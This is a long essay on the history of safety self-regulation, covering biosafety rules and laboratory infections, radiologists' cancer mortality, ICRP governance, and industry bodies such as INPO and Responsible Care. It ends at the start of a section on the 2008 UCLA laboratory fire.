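The required biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. A hospital technician can test a patient's blood for antibodies to Q fever at BSL-2 because the test doesn't involve growing the bacterium. Starting a culture from the same patient requires BSL-3.

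The manual made the laboratory director responsible for these judgments. Directors know the work best, but they also want results and have to keep to a budget. A BSL-3 room costs far more than an ordinary one, so without an outside check, directors had a reason to choose a low level.

### How an advisory manual gained force

NIH already had a way to check recombinant DNA research. It made its guidelines a condition of funding, which gave universities a strong reason to follow them, and institutions set up biosafety committees to review experiments. At the army's medical research institute at Detrick, the committee described in the National Research Council's report consists of the institute's scientists, a representative of the base clinic and one outside virologist. Such committees take the decision away from a single director, but most of their members work for the institution or know its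 work from the inside, so this is still a form of professional self-regulation, enforced through government funding.

The guidelines did not cover naturally occurring microbes. A biologist who spliced a gene into a bacterium might need the committee's approval, but a colleague growing typhoid bacteria from a patient needed none under the same rules. Typhoid had been infecting laboratory workers since 1885. Recombinant DNA research had infected no one, but it was more closely regulated. It had frightened the public, and scientists themselves had asked the government to oversee it.

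For ordinary microbes, biosafety rules became binding through CDC's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)*. The National Research Council's timeline describes compliance as a requirement for laboratories with NIH funding, and the army ordered its own laboratories to follow the latest edition. The sixth edition (2020) still describes the manual as advisory, but acknowledges that some people use it as a regulation. Both descriptions are correct, because the manual has no penalties of its own but a funder or regulator can attach some.

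The strongest penalties were a response to theft and terrorism. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist connections, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The federal government then issued its first rule on "select agents", the microbes and toxins it considers especially dangerous. In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The spores are believed to have come from the army's institute at Detrick.

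Under rules that began taking effect in 2003, a laboratory with select agents has to register, submit to inspections and report any theft, loss or release. The Justice Department vets everyone with access. CDC officials use the biosafety manual when deciding whether to permit the work, so a laboratory that ignores the manual's advice can lose the right to keep the agents. State radiation codes had developed in a similar way, but the officials overseeing select agents got their powers because of a crime against people outside the field.

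### Britain after the smallpox escapes

In March 1973 a young laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox after she watched a colleague harvest the virus from eggs on an open bench. She went into an ordinary hospital ward before doctors recognised the disease. Two visitors to the patient in the next bed caught it from her and died.

The government appointed an inquiry, whose report recommended safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets, according to the National Research Council. Detrick had published the same advice a decade earlier. The government also set up an advisory group on dangerous pathogens to consider which laboratories should handle the worst ones.

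In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. Parker died in September, and her mother caught a mild case and survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court acquitted the university of safety offences in 1979, and the route remains in dispute.

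Parker worked for the same university as the virologists, only one floor away, but she had no part in their research, so the harm she suffered was to a third party.

Britain then made the rules compulsory. Regulations introduced in 1981 required laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator, before working with listed pathogens, and a new committee advised on containment. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated, laboratories gave up or destroyed their stocks of the virus until only two sites held it, one in the United States and one in Russia.

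The two British outbreaks infected five people. The United States had counted thousands of laboratory infections by then and would not publish an advisory manual for another three years. Several things could explain the difference. Britain had passed a general workplace safety law in 1974, and smallpox frightened people more than brucellosis did, especially when it had been almost eradicated. But three of the five victims were visitors or a relative and a fourth was a photographer, so the government could not easily leave deaths like theirs to microbiologists.

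### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The latest edition of the American manual is the sixth, from 2020. Its central principle is that each laboratory should assess the risks of its own procedures, because no manual can cover every combination of microbe and method. CDC and NIH revise it when they see a need. CDC lists the previous revision as completed in 2009 and work on the new one as under way from mid-2015, and it lists no continuing review between editions. The radiation committee of 1928, by contrast, had a fixed date for reconsidering its advice.

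In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out the permanent rules on 20 July 2026 and replaced a 2024 policy.

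The policy bans federal money for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. An outside body must review any experiment that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it. A scientist who realises that a project may have violated the ban must stop work and notify the funder within 24 hours.

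The new policy prohibits some experiments however good the laboratory is. The biosafety levels, in contrast, specify how much containment an experiment needs, and they allow work even on Lassa virus in a sufficiently secure laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar had also ruled out a few experiments, but they expected to reconsider them.

Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), and even some who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will cause confusion. Their concern is reasonable. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the definitions, and one who fails to recognise and report a banned result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so they need to know what counts as a significant negative consequence. Agencies have until mid-January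 2027 to issue guidance, which may settle some of this. Meanwhile, the potentially dangerous projects that NIH has identified remain paused, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The ban also does not cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, and the government says it would need new legislation to regulate that work.

NIH is separately replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, fifty years after the first version. The draft policy, which NIH published on 19 August 2026 in its *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover microbes that cause human disease, whether or not anyone has engineered them. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects that NIH didn't pay for.

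The draft has a broader scope than the existing rules but is less strict about low-risk work. According to NIH's comparison (2026), a single committee member could approve some experiments that now need the full committee. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection to NIH, along with any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. An obvious exposure at BSL-2 now requires immediate notice. Under the draft, institutions would no longer send NIH reports of BSL-2 accidents that needed only first aid. They would handle these accidents themselves and post the reports on their own public websites.

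That last change would make small accidents harder to study. Researchers use them to learn how people become infected, and would have to collect the reports from many separate websites. On the other hand, outsiders could read the reports without filing a freedom of information request, and a required template would make them easier to compare. The public can comment until 19 October 2026, and the existing guidelines stay in force until NIH issues a final policy.

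## Did the rules reduce harm, and whom did they leave out?

Radiologists are a good group for testing whether safety rules saved lives, because their societies' membership lists go back to 1897 and researchers could find out when and how almost every man on them died. Nobody kept comparable lists of laboratory workers, so there is much less evidence that biosafety rules worked.

### How British radiologists died

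Court Brown and Doll published an early study of these deaths, *Expectation of Life and Mortality from Cancer Among British Radiologists*, in 1958. Researchers later added younger radiologists and followed everyone until the start of 1997. *Mortality of british radiologists* (2005), a lecture on the results, covers 2,698 men, of whom 1,198 had died by 1997, 228 of them from cancer. The researchers lost track of only 27 men.

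The researchers compared radiologists with other doctors. Doctors tend to live longer than the average Briton, so a comparison with the whole population could have made a dangerous specialty look safe. They used the death rates of all doctors to calculate how many radiologists would be expected to die of cancer if radiology carried no special risk. The standardised mortality ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by this expected number. A ratio of 1 means that radiologists died of cancer as often as other doctors, and 1.41 means 141 deaths for every 100 expected.

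Radiologists who entered the specialty before 1921 had a cancer death rate 75% higher than other doctors. The extra deaths were mainly from cancers of the skin and pancreas, and possibly from leukaemia, according to *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*, which summarises several such studies.

*100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001) reports that those who registered with a radiological society after 1920 had only 1.04 times the expected number of cancer deaths (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21). The data are therefore consistent with anything from 11% fewer cancer deaths than expected to 21% more. Taken alone, this result suggests that the precautions of 1921 removed nearly all the danger.

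However, the risk rose with time since registration. Among men who had registered more than 40 years earlier, the ratio was 1.41, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.90. An interval that wide implies only about 40 cancer deaths, roughly a dozen more than expected, so the size of the excess is uncertain. The evidence for the upward trend is stronger, since chance alone would produce a trend like it only about twice in a thousand studies. The trend was probably a late effect of radiation on men who registered between 1921 and 1954. The early rules had stopped the burns, as intended, but some radiologists who followed them probably died decades later of cancers caused by radiation.

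The overall ratio of 1.04 also makes the early rules look more effective than they were. Radiologists smoked less than other doctors from 1951 on, which seems to have hidden part of the damage from X-rays. Their deaths from smoking-related cancers were lower than their radiation doses would predict, but *Mortality of british radiologists* reports that their deaths from other cancers were higher than among doctors generally.

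Radiologists who registered after 1954 had no excess of cancer deaths by 1997. But even the first of them had been registered for only about 42 years by then, so hardly any had passed the 40 years after which the excess appeared in the older men. Their lower doses are a better reason than this result to expect that most of them escaped such harm.

American radiologists fared worse. A study of men registered between 1920 and 1969 found a raised death rate from all cancers, with leukaemia and lymphoma especially common among those who registered before 1940. American radiologists had published recommendations since 1922, so written advice did not protect them from cancer either. A third study followed army X-ray technologists trained during the Second World War and found no increase in cancer, but it ended in 1974, before most of them reached the ages when cancer is common.

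### Rules, equipment or changing work?

Even a clear fall in deaths would not prove that the rules caused it. At any given time, British radiologists all worked under the same advice, so there is no group without rules to compare them with. The researchers grouped the men by when they started work, and these periods roughly match changes in the exposure limits. But manufacturers were also improving X-ray equipment over the same years.

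In *X-rays for medical imaging*, a history of radiation protection in medicine, Malone considers shielded tube housings and narrower beams the most important protective development in diagnostic radiology between 1928 and 1960. He credits manufacturers with making housings that now hardly ever fail. A radiologist with a shielded machine was safer even if he had never read the rules. But the rules also influenced the equipment, because published lead thicknesses gave manufacturers a standard to build to. Malone thinks most of the pressure for better shielding came from concern about staff.

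He reports that medical workers received an average of about 70 millisieverts (mSv) a year before 1939, about 2 mSv in the late 1970s and less than 1 mSv by 2020. He puts the annual limit at 600 mSv in 1934, although someone who worked five days a week and took a month's holiday would have been allowed only 500 mSv, and at 50 mSv in the 1970s. Both limits were more than eight times the average dose at the time, so they could have reduced doses in the worst departments but cannot explain why doses in the typical department were so much lower.

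Malone attributes much of the fall to the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, though the dates fit this only partly. The ICRP advised people to keep exposure as low as possible from 1950 on, but it built the principle into a formal system only in 1977, when most of the fall was over.

Changes in the work both lowered and raised the risk. Staff can leave the room during a CT scan, but doctors who guide instruments through a patient's arteries under live X-ray imaging have to stand close to the beam, and they remain an exception to the low average.

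Not everyone followed the rules, either. In 1931 the international committee wondered how many clinics were really carrying out the health checks it had recommended. Malone came across X-ray rooms with unshielded doors, windows or ducts as late as about 2000. Around 2010 he saw a group of regulators and a senior expert argue over whether X-ray departments needed shielded doors at all.

The rules probably reduced harm, but nobody can say by how much. They contributed least to the earliest and largest improvement, because most of the fall in deaths among the pioneers came before Germany published the first code in 1913.

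### Laboratory infections since 1979

By 1978 Robert Pike had counted 4,079 laboratory infections, 168 of them fatal. The fullest count for later years comes from 475 papers and reports published between 1979 and 2015.

| | 1930–1978 | 1979–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Questionnaires and publications | Publications only |
| Infections | 4,079 | About 2,380 with symptoms |
| Average per year | 83 | 64 |
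| Deaths | 168 | 42 |

On these figures, infections fell by almost a quarter. But only a third of the infections in the 1951 survey had been published, so a count based on publications alone could miss most cases. If the same share went unpublished after 1979, the true average would be about 190 a year, more than twice the earlier average. The number of laboratory workers presumably grew a great deal, though, so each person's risk may have fallen even if total infections rose.

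The share of infected people who died fell from about 4% to under 2%. Antibiotics and vaccines probably explain much of this, since they save people whom containment has failed to protect. The bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, which causes meningitis, was an exception, killing 13 of the 43 people who caught it. That rate may overstate the danger, because doctors are more likely to write up a death than a recovery. After a review of 16 such infections, eight of them fatal, the CDC recommended that laboratory staff open samples of blood and spinal fluid only in a biosafety cabinet.

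Laboratory infections can also fall because a disease becomes rarer outside the laboratory. Of the brucellosis and typhoid cases in Pike's collection, 96% dated from before 1955. In a Spanish study of brucellosis in hospital laboratories, the attack rate (the share of exposed people who became infected) was 6.4% in laboratories that found the bacterium fewer than five times a year and 46% in those that found it more than 20 times. If fewer goats are infected, technicians will encounter the bacterium less often and fewer will catch brucellosis, even if their safety practices stay the same.

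### The missing denominators

To measure risk, researchers need to know how many people could have been infected as well as how many were. In Japan, for example, 25 of 28 laboratory workers who caught tuberculosis worked where there was no safety cabinet. If nine out of ten Japanese laboratories had no cabinet, that figure would not be evidence that cabinets protect workers.

An American survey of hospital laboratories for 2002–2004 recorded seven *Brucella* infections and seven *Salmonella* infections, but the published rates were 641 and 1.5 per 100,000 workers, respectively. Both rates can be right only if they were based on very different numbers of people at risk.

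More useful figures come from surveys of British diagnostic laboratories, which found 62.7 infections per 100,000 person-years in 1988–89 and 16.2 in 1994–95, a fall of nearly three-quarters. This is among the best evidence that laboratory work became safer, but it covers only these laboratories and does not show which precaution caused the fall.

Fort Detrick's unusually careful records do not settle the question either, because better vaccines as well as cabinets had reduced its staff's infections.

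The United States has good recent figures mainly for select agents, because laboratories must report any release of them. Scientific American's *Nearly 400 Accidents with Dangerous Pathogens and Biotoxins Reported in U.S. Labs* cites unpublished CDC data on 395 potential releases between 2003 and 2009. These included 77 spills, 46 injuries from needles and other sharp objects, and 196 incidents listed only as a loss of containment. Only seven people became infected, four of them with *Brucella*.

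About 10,000 researchers had access to select agents between 2004 and 2010, and eight of them became infected, or roughly one a year for every 9,000 people. In 1965 G. Briggs Phillips estimated between one and five infections per million working hours in laboratories generally, or about one a year for every 100 to 500 full-time workers. Comparing these rates may overstate the improvement, because many people with access to a select agent may hardly ever have handled one.

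It is also unclear why only seven infections resulted from 395 incidents. Containment and prompt treatment may have prevented many more, or laboratories may have reported many incidents that endangered nobody. Good luck can play a part too, as a mistake in 2007 shows. Organisers of a proficiency test sent 1,317 laboratories in the United States and Canada an unidentified sample containing a *Brucella* strain used in cattle vaccine, with instructions to open it in a cabinet and use BSL-3 practices. The instructions should have protected everyone, but 916 workers had potential exposures, 679 of them high-risk. No one reported brucellosis.

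### Infections that nobody reports

Laboratory staff may hide an infection because they fear punishment or are embarrassed by what looks like a mistake. A technician who thinks she could lose her job for reporting an infection has good reason to say that her fever is flu.

Surveys do not necessarily avoid this problem, because researchers often ask managers. In Utah, researchers asked supervisors about 1,191 diagnostic laboratory workers and calculated an annual rate of 3 infections per 1,000 workers for 1978–1982. The rate was 5.0 in laboratories with fewer than 25 employees and 1.5 in larger ones. Small laboratories may have been more dangerous, but their supervisors may also have known more about their staff's illnesses.

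Publications from 1979 to 2015 include 854 laboratory infections without symptoms, which are usually found only through a blood test. Of the people infected with Q fever, 267 had no symptoms and 195 did, so laboratories that waited for someone to fall ill would have missed more than half of the Q fever infections.

Other infections are discovered by chance. In 2011 CDC described 109 *Salmonella* infections, one of them fatal, linked to teaching and diagnostic laboratories. It identified them through PulseNet, a network for detecting outbreaks of food poisoning. Many of those infected were students, and four children under the age of four caught the infection from others. CDC later warned that pens, notebooks and phones used in the laboratory could carry the bacteria. The teaching laboratories with infections had similar facilities and written policies to those without, but their students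 were less familiar with safety training and the symptoms of infection.

Experts have proposed a national reporting system that would let people report anonymously and without punishment. The United States requires reporting of infections with select agents but has no central system for all laboratory infections. The policy the National Institutes of Health drafted in August 2026 would go further, but only for institutions the agency funds. Without counts of infections and of the people at risk, nobody can work out whether the 1984 biosafety manual lowered the national infection rate.

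### Patients waited longer than staff

X-rays burned patients as well as doctors from the beginning, but Malone notes that the international recommendations of 1928 mention patients only once. In the ICRP's 1959 recommendations, medical exposures took up about half a page out of 22. In 1970, the ICRP published a separate report on protecting patients during X-ray diagnosis. Such reports gave useful technical advice but had less authority than the main recommendations.

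The ICRP has never set a dose limit for patients. Its *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that such limits would often do more harm than good. Radiotherapy has to deliver enough radiation to kill a tumour, and a patient who has already had several scans may urgently need another to find internal bleeding. A worker gets no medical benefit from her dose, so a limit cannot deprive her of treatment.

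Without a dose limit, it matters more whether each examination is necessary and whether a smaller dose would do. In its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP considered medical exposures clearly justified, and acknowledged that the profession had given less attention to reducing them than to reducing exposures from most other uses of radiation. It also noted that doses for similar examinations could differ by a factor of up to 100. Malone argues that many examinations were in fact unnecessary, so the ICRP was too confident that they were justified and had neglected dose reduction.

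European governments were quicker to act. In 1984 they adopted a binding directive on protecting patients. It was barely a page long and required training for radiologists, checks on equipment and monitoring of patients' doses. Some regulators and radiologists objected. Malone suggests the directive was needed partly because the ICRP had said too little and some national radiology communities had not regulated themselves.

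The ICRP devoted a full chapter to patients in 2007 and has since published a report on the ethics of treating them (Publication 157). High patient doses remain a problem. Research discussed at a 2019 meeting found that more than 1% of patients who had repeated CT scans had received over 100 mSv in total, five times the average annual limit the ICRP recommends for workers. Some of these patients needed every scan, but Malone points out that a repeat scan, for example to check whether a tumour has grown, often needs less detail than the first.

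### The public, the miners and the neighbours

The ICRP set limits for the general public in the 1950s, when fallout from nuclear bomb tests was causing widespread alarm. These limits were a tenth of those for workers, because members of the public do not choose to be exposed, nobody monitors their doses, and they already face the risks of their own jobs. These reasons were just as valid in 1928, but radiologists were then mainly worried about their own departments.

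Uranium miners had far less influence than doctors. In the United States, many were Navajo men who dug ore for the nuclear weapons programme. The ICRP did not publish its report on radiation protection in uranium mines until 1977, nearly 50 years after its first recommendations for hospitals.

The published cases of laboratory infection include very few outsiders. From 1979 to 2015, 19 people caught an infection from a laboratory worker, and another eight caught one from those 19. The cases leave out the victims of a 1979 accident in Sverdlovsk, who did not belong to the laboratory and so were not counted. Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant and drifted over nearby districts of the city. By one count, 77 people fell ill and 68 died, compared with 42 deaths in all the recorded laboratory infections in that period.

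Neighbours also have little influence over laboratories. Scientific American reports that many residents near Fort Detrick told the National Research Council they were worried about the army's plan to build a laboratory there for work on Ebola, anthrax and plague. The council's experts agreed that the army's risk assessment was inadequate, partly because it had not considered the full range of accidents that could infect staff. The residents could speak but had no vote on the project, unlike the city councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who halted genetic experiments in 1976.

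### Who chooses the ICRP?

For sixty years the International Congress of Radiology had a say in who sat on the ICRP. The commission picked its members from nominations, and the congress's executive committee approved its choices. In Malone's view, the commission could hardly have been more open to influence from a group with a professional interest in using radiation. He thinks this probably explains why patients remained exempt from dose limits. That explanation may be too simple, given the medical case against such limits, but it fits with how little space the ICRP gave to patients generally.

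The ICRP became an independent charity in 1988. Its members now choose their own successors through a formal election, and ICRP (2025) calls its governing commission a "self-perpetuating board". The anti-nuclear group NIRS uses almost the same words as a criticism, and adds that the ICRP includes no critics of nuclear power and has no authority to decide what risks the public should accept. ECRR (2026) also calls the ICRP self-selected and undemocratic. Its publisher, the European Committee on Radiation Risk, is an advocacy group, not an EU body.

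The two sides agree on how the ICRP chooses its members but disagree about whether this distorts its advice. There is some evidence that it could. The American geneticist Hermann Muller later admitted that he had once proposed too high a dose limit because he was afraid of antagonising people who worked with radiation. In the early 1970s the ICRP tried a new way of setting the workers' limit, comparing the risks of radiation with those of other jobs. In 1974 its secretary, David Sowby, remarked that the result exactly matched the limit it had used for about two decades. The old limit may have been right, but outsiders had reason to wonder whether the experts had chosen assumptions that confirmed it.

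Defenders of the ICRP can reply that somebody has to choose the experts, and that letting governments do it has its own dangers, as the German authorities showed in 1934 when they replaced a Jewish member. The ICRP has also lowered the workers' limit repeatedly, which suggests that it did not serve only the users of radiation. It made the 1990 cut even though some people expected practical difficulties. More recently it has made its reports free to read and published drafts for comment, so critics can object before a report is final, although the ICRP's members still decide whether to change anything.

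The critics have a stronger case on patients than on workers. The ICRP's members often came from the same professions as the workers they were protecting, and they lowered the workers' dose limit as the evidence of cancer grew stronger. Patients had no such connection to the members. After the commission became formally independent of the radiology congress, it at first still paid little attention to patients. Its 1990 recommendations, which appeared two years after the break, devoted about one page in 200 to medical exposures.

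## When does harm to insiders lead to lasting self-regulation?

Radiologists wrote detailed rules for their own protection decades before they paid much attention to their patients' doses. This may be because people take more care to prevent losses they will bear themselves. Self-interest doesn't explain why radiologists needed a committee, though, since each of them already had good reason to protect his own hands.

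### Who pays for the accident

Whether an operator takes a precaution can depend on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points. The accident would cost 1,000, so the precaution saves 20 on average. An operator who bears the whole loss would buy it. An operator who bears a quarter of the loss would save only 5 and so would not buy it, even though the precaution saves everyone together twice what it costs.

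Competition can stop even the first operator from taking the precaution. Suppose two clinics each bear the full cost of their own accidents, so the precaution is worth 10 to each after paying for it. But taking it makes a clinic slower and more expensive, and if only one clinic takes it, business worth 15 moves to the other. The table shows what one clinic gains or loses.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
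|---|---|---|
| Clinic takes the precaution | 10 | −5 |
| Clinic skips it | 15 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the clinic is 5 better off if it skips the precaution. Both clinics therefore skip it and end up with 0 each instead of 10. A shared rule solves this if breaking it brings an average penalty of more than 5. Without a penalty, both clinics can sign the rule and still skip the precaution.

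Accidents can also hurt competitors. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) argue that companies in one industry share a reputation because outsiders can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones. They cite an earlier finding that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%.

Suppose the accident costs the operator 250 and each of 25 competitors 30, which again makes 1,000. No company buys the precaution on its own, because it would pay 10 and save itself only 5. If all 26 buy it, each saves 20, of which 15 comes from the accidents its competitors no longer have. The industry then has a good reason to regulate itself, though each company would do better still if only the others paid. If neighbours bear the other 750 instead of competitors, even a rule for the whole industry would cost each company 10 and save it only 5.

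### Six conditions

The histories of X-rays and laboratory infections suggest six conditions that might decide whether injuries lead to a lasting institution:

- People can see the harm and trace it to the work.
- The harm falls on people with authority over how the work is done.
- A professional society or similar forum exists where they can agree on rules.
- Somebody can measure the hazard, so that others can check whether a precaution works.
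- The remedy leaves the work possible.
- An outside party, such as the state, an insurer or a funder, gives the rules force.

Andrew King, one of the researchers on shared reputation, gives an overlapping list in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He says effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have somebody impartial check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

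Radiology and biosafety can't test the six conditions fairly, because the list came from them. Other industries and professions give a better test.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and about half of the fuel melted. Nobody died, and people living nearby received very small doses of radiation. The owner lost a nearly new reactor, and investors lowered their valuations of electric utilities in general.

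President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Pate quotes the commission's view that obeying government regulations was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry also had to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Pate later ran, before the end of 1979.

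INPO's founding chairman explained the reasoning this way: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this remark. He conducted well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling, and credited INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

The utilities were also financially exposed to each other's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners have to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the responsible plant's insurance covers. The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney calls this a suicide pact. He also claims that an American plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO, which would make membership voluntary only in name.

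INPO has about 300 employees and 60 more people on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its reviewers visit plants and write up serious weaknesses, with their causes, as "areas for improvement". INPO then works with the plant to correct them. It also collects the same performance data from every plant, so executives can compare their reactors with everyone else's.

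The chief executives of the utilities sit on INPO's board. They also attend a closed session where, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, they see the plants ranked from best to worst. A chief executive near the bottom of the list faces peers whose companies could suffer for his mistakes, and he has the authority to order changes at his own company, which a technician with a complaint lacks.

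INPO does not publish its plant evaluations. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents neighbours of a badly run plant from finding out what INPO knows about it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives INPO's self-regulation much of its force. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It describes two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant and the NRC then did its own inspection, ordering a shutdown in one of them.

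INPO's accreditation of training programmes is directly tied to an NRC rule. Five-person panels, with three members from outside the nuclear utilities, decide every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation, and the NRC reviews the process annually. With outsiders in the majority, the industry would find it difficult to go easy on its members.

The case meets all six conditions, and INPO still operates after 47 years. Its effect on plant safety is harder to determine. Place, the executive in Gallier's interview, says that just under 70% of plants are in the category that needs the least attention, and that the industry has beaten its yearly targets for reducing serious events since 2020. INPO chose those categories and targets itself. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after 1979, so even a clear fall in accidents would not show whether INPO or the NRC was responsible.

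INPO also had unusually favourable circumstances. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists only 26 utilities and 66 sites. King and Lenox write that government regulation reduced competition between the utilities. A utility that did not have to undercut its neighbours gained less from skipping a precaution than the clinics in the invented example did.

### Offshore oil and the INPO model

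In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama's commission on the accident took an interest in INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any similar body for oil would be in addition to strong federal regulation. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) describes one version, in which the body would give its evaluations of drilling projects to insurers and regulators. An insurer could then charge a careless company more, even if the company's competitors were unwilling to punish it.

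*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, concludes that the offshore industry will not reduce risk enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone is not enough. It also reports that nine of the 11 dead worked for Transocean, a contractor for BP, which had overall responsibility for the well. In a survey of Transocean's crew a few weeks before the deaths, 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

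Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* argued that the industry should seriously consider a self-policing body. The companies created a Center for Offshore Safety, which shares information and guidance, but World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* reports that not all of them take part and that there is little evidence of collective work on safety culture. They did better on the technical side. The National Academies credit them with better equipment for capping a runaway well and updates to more than 250 standards, and consider the overall effect on risk positive but incomplete.

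The accident cost BP tens of billions of dollars, so it did hurt an organisation with authority. But the oil companies could agree on better equipment without judging one another's managers, which is INPO's main job.

### Chemical makers after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Most were residents of the city, so the physical harm was overwhelmingly to third parties. The harm to insiders was a loss of trust in every chemical company. Barnett and King report that insurers became more reluctant to cover any chemical operation, even one that posed no danger to the public.

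Public opinion had been turning against the industry anyway. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after Bhopal. It made participation a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and relations with neighbours.

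The codes required companies to run certain programmes but did not specify what the programmes had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. By the time of their study the association had not expelled a single member for poor performance, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law limits how far companies may punish their rivals.

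King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, and the researchers used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's reported emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type of production would emit.

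The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than others of their size and type. Polluters may join to improve or to look respectable. The results after 1990 favour the second explanation, because members improved no faster than non-members and, in some statistical models, improved more slowly.

The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak, because the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or done better on accidents, which the study did not measure. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, and King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to clean up. Still, if Responsible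 Care had made its members much cleaner than other companies, a study of this size should have detected it.

Barnett and King asked instead whether the programme protected the industry from the consequences of its members' accidents. They found 92 accidents at American chemical companies between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations (735 in all) moved over five days, compared with the movement predicted from the rest of the stock market.

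| Period | Average loss to companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care | negligible |

The first row is the least certain because only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. Investors might also have gradually forgotten Bhopal. Barnett and King checked for this and found no significant effect of time, though the effect of gradual forgetting is hard to separate from the effect of starting a programme.

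The benefit was that accidents at member companies stopped hurting other companies. Members were no better protected than non-members, so non-members benefited without joining. Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. A town official who had seen the safety equipment was less likely to treat one fire as proof that all chemical plants were dangerous.

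Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care repaired the industry's reputation without making members reduce pollution faster. This is a serious problem for the theory that a shared reputation makes companies police one another. If one company's accident no longer hurts the rest, they have less reason to care how it runs its plants. INPO avoided this problem, perhaps because the NRC would have noticed if a plant was in worse condition than its reputation suggested.

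The programme later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme, and cites a federal government report in support. *Voluntary Codes* notes, though, that in many countries a company could belong to the chemical association without taking part in Responsible Care.

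### University chemists

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was filling a plastic syringe with a liquid that catches fire in air. The plunger came out, and the liquid set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

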